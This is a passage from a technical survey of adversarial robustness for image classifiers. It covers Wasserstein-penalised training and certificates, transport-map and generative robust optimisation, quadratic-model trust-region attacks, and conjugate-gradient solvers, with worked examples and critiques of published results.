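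A small change in θ affects the maximum directly, through the loss, and indirectly, by moving δ*. The indirect effect is zero to first order because the objective's gradient with respect to δ is zero at δ*, so the trainer doesn't need to differentiate through the ascent steps.

For the loss θδ with λ = 2, the penalised objective θδ − δ² peaks at δ* = θ/2, where its value is θ²/4. At θ = 4, δ* is 2 and the derivative of θ²/4 with respect to θ is also 2. Differentiating θδ with respect to θ while holding δ at 2 gives the same result. If the attack stopped at δ = 1.8, this second calculation would give 1.8.

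If the inner problem has two maximisers, they can give different slopes in θ, and the maximum may have a kink at that θ. Strong concavity prevents this by making the maximiser unique. Sinha and colleagues also prove that the maximiser then moves by at most a constant divided by λ − M for each unit of change in θ, so the training objective is smooth.

### What an inexact maximiser does to training

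In practice the ascent stops after a few steps. Let η be the most by which the attack can fall short of the penalised maximum, and F the training objective, which averages that maximum over the data. For stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that after T updates

average of ‖gradient of F‖² ≤ 2C²η/(λ − M) + σ√(8SΔ/T)

C is the most the weight gradient can change per unit of perturbation, σ² bounds the noise from using individual images, S bounds how fast the gradient of F changes, and Δ bounds how far F starts above its lowest value.

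More training shrinks only the second term of the bound. If the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04 after 10,000 updates, the bound is 0.05. After a million updates, the second term is 0.004 and the bound is 0.014. Getting the bound below 0.01 requires a more accurate inner maximisation, which reduces the first term. At λ = 2M, ten more ascent steps cut the distance from the maximiser about a thousandfold and the squared error in the weight gradient about a millionfold.

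Even a bound of zero would guarantee only a stationary point of F, which need not be its minimum. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) bounds F itself for losses that are convex in the weights. This bound has the same form, a term that shrinks with training plus the average shortfall of the attacks. It holds even when the attack problem isn't concave, but then the shortfall isn't guaranteed to be small.

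### A certificate

The duality formula also gives an upper bound on the loss under attack. For any trained model, any set of test images and any λ ≥ 0,

average worst-case loss when each image has budget ρ
≤ highest average loss when the average budget is ρ
≤ λρ + average penalised maximum

The first inequality holds because an attack that respects the budget on every image also respects it on average. In the four-size example with ρ = 2 and λ = 1, the three values are 1.7, 2.25 and 2.5. The gap between 1.7 and 2.25 arises because the average constraint lets the attacker perturb some images more than others. Setting λ = 0.75 closes the gap between the second and third values.

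For each λ, the bound is exact at one budget, the average size of the perturbations that λ selects. At λ = 1 the selected perturbations have size 1, and the bound for a budget of 1 is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the true worst case.

This bound covers attacks that nobody has tried, unlike the loss reached by a particular attack. It requires the true penalised maximum, but strong concavity limits the error from stopping the ascent early. If the gradient of the penalised objective has length r when the ascent stops, the maximum is at most r²/(2(λ − M)) higher than the value reached. With r = 0.1 and λ − M = 10, this gap is at most 0.0005.

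The certificate bounds the average loss, and therefore also the error rate. When the model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the average loss under attack is at most 0.1, the model misclassifies at most 14.4% of the images.

Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term to cover images that the model has never seen. The term grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights in the model and n is the number of training images. With a million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this factor alone is about 4, far too large for a useful bound on the loss. They acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical uses. The certificate for a given set of test images doesn't need this term.

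### Results on small problems

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with one class inside a ring and the other outside. The networks used either ReLU or ELU activations. ELU equals z for positive inputs and exp(z) − 1 for negative ones, and it has no kink at zero because its slope approaches 1 from both sides. With λ = 4, the penalised problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network, and the learned boundary was nearly symmetrical around the centre, whereas the ReLU network's boundary was lopsided.

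On MNIST they trained a convolutional ELU network with λ ≈ 0.74 and 15 ascent steps per image. The penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training points. They compared this network with others trained on FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD attacks, setting the ℓ2 budget of these attacks to the root-mean-square size of the penalised perturbations. Every network classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the network trained with the penalty made the fewest errors. Training with the penalty took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods.

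The certificate was almost equal to the measured worst-case loss near the average budget reached in training, and it remained valid at other budgets. But the plots omit the statistical error term, so they support the certificate for a given dataset more than the claim about unseen data.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a simulated agent to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary perturbed the state after each move, with a penalty on the size of the perturbations. When they doubled the pole's mass, the agent kept it balanced for an average of 334 steps out of 400, compared with 150 for an agent trained without the adversary. In easier conditions, both agents balanced the pole for all 400 steps.

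### Can the penalty be large enough in practice?

The guarantees fail for ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues adapt a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues to show that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for such networks. A solver that always found the worst perturbation could also solve every case of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. This result concerns the hardest networks, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained network.

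A larger penalty doesn't remove the kinks in a ReLU network's loss. Two ReLUs can produce the loss |δ|, and |δ| − (λ/2)δ² has two equal maxima, at 1/λ and −1/λ, however large λ is. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations. Smoothing helps, but M tends to grow as Softplus gets closer to ReLU, and λ has to grow with it.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that realistic networks rarely meet the condition on λ. Even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and they cite loose upper bounds of around a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is generally even harder to bound. If M were a million and the input gradient had length 10, a weight of 2M would limit the perturbation to 0.00001, and training would be almost the same as ordinary training.

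Sinha and colleagues avoid a worst-case bound on M by computing the Hessian at each training point and counting the points with strong concavity, which can give a figure such as 98%. This is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee, since the curvature may differ at the points the ascent passes through. There was also little margin in the choice of λ. When they halved it on MNIST, more than 10% of the training points lost strong concavity, and the differences between the training methods became less clear.

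They accept that at small λ their method is a heuristic like any other. Compared with networks trained on large ℓ∞ budgets, theirs did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks but worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. The theory doesn't cover an ℓ∞ penalty, because subtracting the squared ℓ∞ norm doesn't add downward curvature in every direction. For that norm they use a proximal step that caps all pixel changes at a common level, but this has no guarantee.

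### Learning where to move the images

More recent work allows the penalised problem to have several maxima and looks for better ones. A transport map T assigns each image x its perturbed version T(x). *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) searches over such maps instead of over distributions, which turns the Wasserstein penalty into a quadratic penalty on T(x) − x.

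Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the fact that the best map must be cyclically monotone, which means that no exchange of destinations among any number of images can reduce the total squared distance. An exchange leaves the total loss unchanged, because the perturbed images are the same, so if it reduced the distance, the original map would not be optimal.

Running gradient ascent separately for each image can violate this condition. In one example, the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6, but swapping the destinations would reduce the total to 28.0. The Monge gap is the average squared distance saved by the best reassignment of destinations. Multiplying it by the penalty per unit of squared distance gives a lower bound on the attack's shortfall.

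They propose two remedies:

- Multi-start ascent alternates between gradient ascent and reassignment. In each reassignment, every image in the batch takes whichever current perturbed image gives it the highest penalised loss, and several images may choose the same one. The method finds a near-optimal map with high probability if the batch is large enough, but the required size grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the guarantee has no practical force for photographs.
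- The second method trains another network to produce the map. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, at kinks, one of its subgradients). The network's design makes its output convex in its input, and the gradient of that output gives the perturbed image.

The step size is hard to choose because the curvature varies. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues estimate the curvature from the last step. If s is the last change in position and y the resulting drop in the gradient, the Barzilai–Borwein rule sets the next step size to ‖s‖²/(sᵀy). For example, if a move of 0.1 lowers the gradient by 2, the estimated curvature is 20 and the step size is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. When sᵀy is not positive, the objective is not curving downward along the step, and the method uses a default size. It also halves any step that raises the objective by less than a small fraction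 of the increase predicted from the gradient.

They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier and an ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Monge gap | Time relative to PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed budget | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 0.0008 | 1 |
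| Separate penalised ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 0.0008 | 2.0 |
| Random sampling of perturbations (WFR) | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 0.0056 | 9.7 |
| Unrestricted network map | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 0.0033 | 16.8 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 0.0005 | 5.5 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 0.0000001 | 6.1 |

The convex network gains almost nine points over separate ascent under AutoAttack. It also beats an unrestricted network of the same depth and width by 13 points, which is good evidence that restricting the network to convex functions helps.

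It is less clear that wasted movement explains the gains. The penalty in these runs was 30 per unit of squared distance, so a Monge gap of 0.0008 accounts for a shortfall of only about 0.024 in the penalised loss. WFR has the largest gap in the table and is still more robust than separate ascent. Reaching better maxima may matter more. The curvature-based step size does not fully explain the gains either, since multi-start ascent worked better with constant steps.

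Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for the highest possible robustness and left out the extra regularisation that leading defences use. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test photographs, ordinary training still gave the highest accuracy, 87.12%, compared with 82.56% for the convex-network map.

### Keeping the worst case plausible

A Wasserstein ball limits how far data can move but doesn't ensure that the result is realistic. For example, a small change to a pedestrian's predicted path may produce a movement that no pedestrian would make. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) restricts the adversary to distributions that a chosen generative model can produce. The adversary adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average loss of its samples. The budget limits how far these samples can be from the original ones, as measured by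 the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. As in the attacks with adaptive multipliers, the penalty weight on the divergence rises when the samples exceed the budget and falls otherwise.

Under this restriction, the mixing argument that made the duality exact no longer holds. Drawing half the samples from one generator and half from another gives a valid distribution, but there may be no single generator in the family that produces it. Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence bound only for the average over successive generators. They also assume that each step finds the global maximum of the Lagrangian. If the steps only approximate this maximum, their average error is added to the bound.

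They tested the method on two decision problems:

| Adversary | Extra cost of stock orders in rare conditions | Robot collisions in 200 tasks | Robot reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.63 | 22 | 200 |
| Reweights the original samples | 26.63 | 14 | 200 |
| Moves samples freely (Wasserstein) | 18.41 | 34 | 142 |
| Restricted to a generator | 9.01 | 11 | 195 |

In the first problem, a planner must order stock before demand is known. The extra cost is measured against a planner who knows the true distribution. In the second problem, a robot plans a route among pedestrians using SocialGAN, a pretrained model of how people walk. The free adversary made the robot less safe than no adversary did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to perturbed paths that no longer resemble SocialGAN's predictions. The restricted adversary led to only three fewer collisions than reweighting, and the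 200 tasks come from 50 scenes, so the robot results are stronger evidence against the free adversary than for preferring the restricted one to reweighting.

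## Replacing the loss with a quadratic model

A penalty makes the best perturbation easy to find if it outweighs the curvature of the loss everywhere near the image, but for a neural network nobody knows how large that curvature is. An attacker can sidestep the difficulty by replacing the loss with its quadratic model, the second-order Taylor approximation at x. Without the constant L(x), this is

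Q(δ) = gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The quadratic model Q has the same curvature at every δ, so a single Hessian determines how large the penalty must be. Its maximiser under an ℓ2 budget can also be computed exactly, even when Q curves upward. How well that maximiser works as an attack depends on how closely Q approximates the real loss.

### Solving the penalised model

With a penalty of (λ/2)‖δ‖², the gradient of the objective is g + Hδ − λδ. It is zero when

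(λI − H)δ = g

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, this equation divides the gradient's component by λ − h. Compared with the gradient, the solution therefore leans towards the directions in which the loss curves upward most.

The solution is a unique maximum only if λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of H. If λ is smaller, the objective grows without limit along the corresponding eigenvector. The equation usually still has a solution, but that solution is not a maximum.

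Take an image with two pixels, g = (1, 2) and H = diag(3, 1). The loss is steeper in the second pixel but curves upward more in the first. The equation gives δ = (1/(λ − 3), 2/(λ − 1)). The last two columns of the table show Q for perturbations of the same size in two other directions:

| λ | δ | Size | Q at δ | Q along g | Q along H⁻¹g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.14, 0.22) | 0.264 | 0.643 | 0.640 | 0.601 |
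| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.77 |
| 4 | (1, 0.67) | 1.20 | 4.06 | 3.70 | 3.33 |
| 3.5 | (2, 0.8) | 2.15 | 9.92 | 8.06 | 7.05 |
| 3.1 | (10, 0.95) | 10.05 | 162.4 | 93.1 | 74.6 |

At λ = 5 the maximiser changes both pixels equally, although the gradient is twice as large for the second. Q is 2.00 there, only slightly more than the 1.93 reached by a perturbation of the same size along the gradient. As λ falls towards 3, the maximiser's size and its advantage over the gradient direction both grow without limit, because the curvature term grows with the square of the size. Below 3 the equation's solution is no longer a maximiser. At λ = 2 it is (−1, 2), which moves the first pixel against the gradient and gives a Q of 6.5, while the best perturbation of that size reaches about 10.5.

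*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) used the same objective to find the pixels that matter most to a prediction. It computed the largest eigenvalue for each image and, in the notation used here, set λ to 20 above it. With a much smaller margin, numerical error in the eigenvalue could make the problem non-concave.

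Plain gradient ascent also accounts for some of the curvature. Under the quadratic model, m steps of length β from δ = 0 multiply the gradient's component along each eigenvector by ((1 + βh)ᵐ − 1)/h. *IPF-RDA* (2025), a paper on data augmentation, uses this formula in a proof. In the example, three steps with β = 0.1 give (0.40, 0.66). Scaled to size 0.707, this perturbation reaches Q = 1.96, about halfway between the value for the gradient direction and the maximum.

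### From the penalty to an ℓ2 budget

Maximising Q subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is a trust-region problem. The name comes from general-purpose optimisers that solve such a problem at every step and trust their quadratic model only within a certain distance. Jiang and Li (2019), in *Hölderian error bounds and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for the trust region subproblem*, state its optimality conditions for a minimum. For the maximum, δ is a global solution exactly when some λ satisfies all of these:

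1. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
2. (λI − H)δ = g
3. No eigenvalue of H is larger than λ.
4. λ ≥ 0
5. λ(ε − ‖δ‖) = 0

Without the eigenvalue condition, these are the usual KKT conditions, which a merely local solution can also satisfy. The eigenvalue condition makes the penalised objective concave, so any point that satisfies all the conditions is a global solution.

The penalty weight λ is thus the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint. Since the penalty is λ times half the squared size of the perturbation, it grows at a rate of λε per unit of size when the size is ε. At λ = 5 and ε = 0.707, this rate is about 3.54.

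The maximum of Q is easy to find even when Q curves upward, because Q can be made concave without changing its maximum within the budget. If the largest eigenvalue h is positive, every solution uses the whole budget, so ‖δ‖ = ε. Adding ½h(ε² − ‖δ‖²) to Q removes all the upward curvature and leaves Q unchanged where ‖δ‖ = ε. In the example with ε = 0.707, the new function is δ₁ + 2δ₂ − δ₂² + 0.75. It is concave, and its maximum within the budget is still 2.00, at (0.5, 0.5). For the same reason, projected gradient methods can find the global solution of a trust-region problem if they start from a suitable point. Jiang and Li prove that these methods eventually converge at a linear rate, except in one special case where they are slower.

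An attacker usually knows ε and has to find λ. The size of δ falls steadily as λ rises, so the attacker can try values of λ until the size of δ matches ε, as Al Daas and Gould (2025) describe in *Extended-Krylov-Subspace Methods for Trust-Region and Norm-Regularization Subproblems*. Each value requires solving another linear system, but the solutions have a lot in common. In four test problems with 10,000 variables, Al Daas and Gould computed solutions for 100,000 values of λ, and these lay almost entirely in a subspace of 35 to 38 dimensions.

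These results depend on the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, even a quadratic model is NP-hard to maximise in general, and limits on the pixels cause the same difficulty.

### The hard case

The search over λ can fail if the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector. If the gradient in the example is changed to g = (0, 2), the equation gives δ = (0, 2/(λ − 1)), whose size rises towards 1 as λ falls to 3. No λ above 3 therefore produces a large enough perturbation for a budget of 2.

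At λ = 3, the equation for the first pixel is 0 · δ₁ = 0, which allows any δ₁. The attacker can use the rest of the budget on that pixel, in either direction, which gives the two solutions (√3, 1) and (−√3, 1). Both reach Q = 7, whereas using the whole budget along the gradient gives 6. Gradient ascent from δ = 0 stops at 6 because the gradient's first component stays zero. A small random start avoids this.

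Definitions of "hard" vary. Jiang and Li call a problem with upward curvature hard whenever the gradient lacks this component, even if the budget is small enough for the usual formula. Al Daas and Gould use the term only when the budget is also too large for the formula. *Implicit regularity and linear convergence rates for the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) gives an example that is hard only under the first definition. Restated as a maximisation, it has g = (3, 0), H = diag(−1, 1) and a budget of 1. The solution is (1, 0) with λ = 2, which is above H's largest eigenvalue, 1.

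With real data, a component that is exactly zero is very unlikely, and Al Daas and Gould call the hard case a "probability-zero possibility". *Linear Constrained Rayleigh Quotient Optimization* (2019), which studies a related problem, adds that the hard case is not really hard to compute. A component that is nearly zero is more troublesome because it can make λI − H ill-conditioned. With g = (0.001, 2) and a budget of 2, λ is only about 0.0006 above the largest eigenvalue of H, and λI − H has a condition number of about 3,500.

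### Newton's formula finds the wrong point

Newton's method steps to the point where the gradient of Q is zero, δ = −H⁻¹g. This is the penalised solution with λ = 0, so it is a maximum only if every eigenvalue of H is negative. In the example every eigenvalue is positive, so −H⁻¹g = (−0.33, −2) is the minimum of Q, where Q = −2.17.

Reversing the sign does not fix the formula. Scaled to size 0.707, +H⁻¹g gives Q = 1.77, which is less than the plain gradient gives. Dividing by the curvature favours the flattest directions, while the maximiser must favour those that curve upward most. When all the eigenvalues are positive, H⁻¹g never gives a larger Q than the gradient at the same size, because neither its linear term nor its curvature term is larger.

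Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) made this mistake in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*. They set the derivative of Q to zero but lost the minus sign, so their attack, SOAE, steps along +H⁻¹g. It still did well in their tests. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy was 42.9% under PGD, 40.6% under AutoAttack and 38.2% under SOAE. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the figures were 55.4%, 48.7% and 40.3%. The formula is unlikely to be the reason, because SOAE recomputes the gradient several times and solves each linear system only approximately, starting from g, so its steps may differ a good deal from H⁻¹g.

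The same direction appears in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a method for fast adversarial training. *SORA* measures how far the gradient turns between an image and its perturbed version. The gradient doesn't turn if the perturbation follows H⁻¹g (or its counterpart when H has no inverse), which the paper calls the optimal second-order step. But a perturbation that preserves the gradient's direction doesn't necessarily maximise the loss. In the two-pixel example, moving along H⁻¹g leaves the gradient pointing along (1, 2), but H⁻¹g is the worst of the three directions in the table. The mistake does no harm in practice because the method uses the sign of the gradient instead.

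### How much loss the model can miss

Let δ_A be the worst case for the real loss and δ_Q the maximiser of the quadratic model, both within the budget. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that their losses differ by at most

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3

where M bounds the third derivatives of the loss and, for an ℓ2 budget, ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Qian and colleagues repeat this bound for SOAE.

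The bound is correct but very loose. If the loss in the two-pixel example is exactly quadratic, δ_Q is the worst case and the difference is zero, but the bound is 6.16, three times the attack's total gain. Its first term alone is twice the gain that a linear model predicts. The proof never uses that δ_Q maximises Q, so the same bound holds for a random perturbation or for leaving the image unchanged.

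Using that fact gives a much better result. Write the real loss as

L(x + δ) = L(x) + Q(δ) + R(δ)

where R is the remainder, everything that the quadratic model leaves out. The loss that the attack misses is then

L(x + δ_A) − L(x + δ_Q) = [Q(δ_A) − Q(δ_Q)] + R(δ_A) − R(δ_Q)

The bracket is zero or negative, because no perturbation within the budget has a higher Q than δ_Q. The missed loss is therefore at most twice the largest remainder within the budget. If the third derivative along any unit direction is at most M, the remainder is at most Mε³/6 and the missed loss is at most Mε³/3. This bound does not depend on g or H, so a steep or sharply curved loss adds no error as long as its curvature is constant across the budget. If a solver's solution has a Q that is η below the maximum, the bound grows by η.

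The same argument bounds the error of a linear model by Cε², where C is the largest curvature. With C = M = 3 and a budget of ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.03 for the linear model and 0.001 for the quadratic model. Halving the budget divides the linear model's bound by four and the quadratic model's by eight.

### What the Hessian of a ReLU network leaves out

The bound in terms of M requires a smooth loss, but ReLU networks have kinks. Singla and colleagues used the formula given earlier to prove that, away from the kinks, the Hessian of these networks' cross-entropy loss has no negative eigenvalues. If a step v changes the logits by a₁, …, a_K, the curvature vᵀHv is the variance of these changes, with each class weighted by its probability, so it can't be negative. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends Singla and colleagues'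 proof to two-class networks with a single sigmoid output.

So at an ordinary point, the quadratic model of a ReLU network never curves downward. Its maximiser therefore always uses the full budget, and Newton's formula never gives a maximum.

The Hessian also often adds little to the gradient. With two classes, it has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is parallel to the gradient, so the quadratic maximiser points along the gradient for every budget. Singla and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds with many classes if the model is confident. If such a model spreads the remaining probability equally over the wrong classes, the curvature along the gradient in logit space is about K times the curvature in any perpendicular direction, where K is the number of classes.

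They checked this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard ReLU network. Solutions with and without the Hessian were nearly the same when the network was confident and differed clearly when it was not. Attackers mostly start from images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, where including the Hessian makes little difference. For attacks that use the margin between logits as their loss, the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero, so the quadratic model is the same as the linear one.

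The Hessian leaves out the curvature at the loss's kinks. Suppose the loss of a one-pixel image has slope 1 for δ above −0.1, but rises by 5 per unit as δ decreases below −0.1. This kink doesn't affect any derivative at the original image, δ = 0, so the quadratic model is a straight line. With a budget of 0.2, the model's maximum is at δ = 0.2, where the loss has risen by 0.2, but at δ = −0.2 the loss has risen by 0.4.

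One remedy is to measure curvature from two gradients a realistic distance apart, which captures the kinks in between. SORA uses such a measurement to choose the length of a single step along p = sign(g). Under the quadratic model, a step of length α raises the loss by

α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, the best length is ‖g‖₁/|pᵀHp|. Otherwise, the longest allowed step is best. For example, if a step of 0.02 lowers the slope along p from 10 to 8, the slope would reach zero at 0.1, which is the best length. With the exact Hessian of a ReLU network, pᵀHp is never negative, so the rule would always give the longest step. Any shortening in such a network must therefore come from the kinks.

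Training already requires the gradient at the perturbed image, and Teymourian and colleagues apply the estimate from earlier batches to the next one, so their method adds negligible computation. Their rule gave the longest step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10 but kept adjusting the step length on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. The PathMNIST network trained with the rule had 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 17.2% without it.

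### Why robust networks suit the model better

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared ten-step PGD on the real loss with attacks that used three steps of an iterative solver on the quadratic model. The quadratic attacks were as successful as PGD or slightly more so against robust networks, but much weaker against ordinary ones. Ten-step PGD is not the worst-case attack, so matching it doesn't prove that the quadratic model is accurate, but the difference between robust and ordinary networks is what we would expect from the remainder bound.

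Kinks are part of the explanation, and the softmax is another. Even inside a single linear region, the cross-entropy of a confident model starts almost flat and then turns upward sharply. The table compares two invented two-class models for a perturbation of size 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10. The lead is the difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong class, and the slope is how fast that lead shrinks per unit of distance:

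| Model | Lead | Slope | Rise in loss under Q | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 20 | 0.055 | 3.05 |
| Robust | 2 | 2 | 0.172 | 0.186 |

For the ordinary model, Q underestimates the damage by a factor of more than 50. Q still gives the right direction because there are only two classes. With more classes, an error this large can also change which direction looks best, because a class with almost no probability at the original image hardly affects H. Adversarial training tends to make models less confident and their logits less steep, and both effects bring the loss closer to its quadratic model.

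### TEAM

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, built an attack directly on the quadratic model. They approximate the score of one class instead of the loss, using either its logit or its probability. To make the model miss the correct class, the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and the Hessian of the correct class's score.
2. Minimise the quadratic model of this score subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ C, using the Lagrangian and its dual.
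3. If the label has not changed, raise C by 0.01 and repeat.

The paper relies only on weak duality and calls the result approximately optimal, because the Hessian of a network may have eigenvalues of either sign. A stronger claim holds for an ℓ2 budget. The trust-region conditions guarantee a valid multiplier whatever the signs, so the only approximation is the quadratic model itself. The choice of score matters more, because with ReLU the Hessian of a logit is zero and the attack becomes linear, although the paper requires a differentiable activation function.

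In tests on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, TEAM changed every label. With the logit as the score, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.29 on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, which repeats a linear approximation, averaged 1.66 and 0.16 but failed on 12% and 19% of the images. For randomly chosen target labels, TEAM had smaller distances than Carlini and Wagner's attack, with 1.84 against 2.21 on MNIST and 0.50 against 0.62 on CIFAR-10. The 0.62 is suspicious because the same table lists only 0.35 for their attack on the hardest CIFAR-10 target, and a well-run attack should need a larger perturbation for the hardest target than for a random one.

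TEAM also needs the full Hessian H, which the paper acknowledges is computationally demanding. It offers a less demanding version that replaces H with ggᵀ, a matrix built from the gradient g alone. The resulting step points along the gradient, so this version loses all information about curvature.

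## Conjugate gradient and other solvers

TEAM, the attack at the end of the previous section, either builds the whole Hessian or discards its curvature information. Iterative solvers avoid both because they need only Hessian-vector products Hv, each of which takes only a few times as long to compute as a gradient.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. The simplest way to estimate it is to compute the gradient at two points a small distance t apart:

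Hv ≈ (g(x + tv) − g(x)) / t

Suppose the loss is x₁²x₂, so its gradient is (2x₁x₂, x₁²). At x = (1, 2) with v = (1, 0), the exact Hessian-vector product is (4, 2). With t = 0.1, the gradients at x + tv and x are (4.4, 1.21) and (4, 1), and dividing their difference by t gives the estimate (4, 2.1).

A shorter step reduces this error but introduces another. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, points out that the computer then subtracts two nearly identical gradients, and most of their digits cancel. For the second entry of the example, whose true value is 2, the errors in 32-bit arithmetic are roughly:

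| Step length t | Error from the step | Rounding error, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 2 |

The best step here is a little under 0.001. The rounding error at the bottom of the table can be as large as the answer.

Pearlmutter's remedy takes the limit t → 0 by calculus. For each line of the program that computes the gradient, it adds a line that computes the result's rate of change along v. In the example, 2x₁x₂ becomes 2v₁x₂ + 2x₁v₂, and x₁² becomes 2x₁v₁, which gives (4, 2) without using t. The extra work is about the same as computing one more gradient.

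Automatic differentiation libraries can now compute Hessian-vector products for any network. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX. In PyTorch it took four to five times as long for two transformer networks, possibly because the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler for them. The benchmark took derivatives with respect to the weights, but the method is the same for inputs. *Position* (2025), a paper on software for curvature matrices, still warns that these products can require too much computation for some uses. Computing the full Hessian would require far more, since it takes one product per column, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

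For ReLU networks the two methods can also disagree because only the difference of gradients is affected by a kink between the two points. Such a kink makes the estimate nonlinear in v, and the guarantees of the solvers below assume linearity.

### The algorithm

Conjugate gradient (CG), which Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952, solves Aδ = g when A is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. For the penalised quadratic model, A = λI − H, so Ap is λp minus one Hessian-vector product. The algorithm keeps a perturbation δ, a residual r = g − Aδ and a search direction p:

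1. Start with δ = 0, r = g and p = g.
2. Compute Ap.
3. Set α = rᵀr / pᵀAp and add αp to δ.
4. Subtract αAp from r.
5. Set β to the new rᵀr divided by the old one, replace p with r + βp, and go back to step 2 unless r is small enough.

The residual is the gradient of the penalised model at δ, and α takes the perturbation to the highest point along p. For the two-pixel example, with g = (1, 2), H = diag(3, 1) and λ = 5, the matrix A is diag(2, 4):

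| Step | p | pᵀAp | α | New δ | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 18 | 0.278 | (0.278, 0.556) | 0.694 |
| 2 | (0.494, −0.123) | 0.549 | 0.45 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |

The first step of conjugate gradient follows the gradient and reaches 93% of the best penalised value. The second step reaches the exact solution. Steepest ascent, which always follows the current residual, would be at (0.463, 0.463) after two steps and would keep zigzagging.

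The difference comes from β, which makes successive directions conjugate (p₁ᵀAp₂ = 0), so a step along the second direction does not undo the maximisation along the first. After k steps, CG has found the best perturbation among all linear combinations of g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g, which form a Krylov subspace.

Without rounding errors, CG finishes in at most as many steps as A has distinct eigenvalues. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss and ten classes, the Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and the gradient lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. Nine steps are therefore enough for a CIFAR-10 image, although it has 3,072 input values. With two classes, one step is enough because the solution points along the gradient.

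### Larger budgets take more steps

For a general Hessian, the speed of CG depends on the condition number

κ = (λ − smallest eigenvalue of H) / (λ − largest eigenvalue of H)

A standard bound says that after k steps, the share of the best penalised value still missing is at most

4 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²ᵏ

For gradient ascent with the best fixed step length, the corresponding bound is ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))²ᵏ. The next table gives the number of steps that guarantee 99% of the best value. The weights and sizes are those of the two-pixel example, but the step counts apply to a problem with any number of pixels and the same condition number. (With two pixels, CG always finishes in two steps.)

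| λ | Size of the solution | κ | CG steps | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.707 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2.15 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.1 | 10.05 | 21 | 7 | 25 |
| 3.01 | 100 | 201 | 22 | 232 |

A larger budget means a smaller λ, closer to the largest eigenvalue. The denominator of κ then approaches zero, so κ grows and CG needs more iterations. The first CG step reaches 93% of the best value at λ = 5 but only 25% at λ = 3.1.

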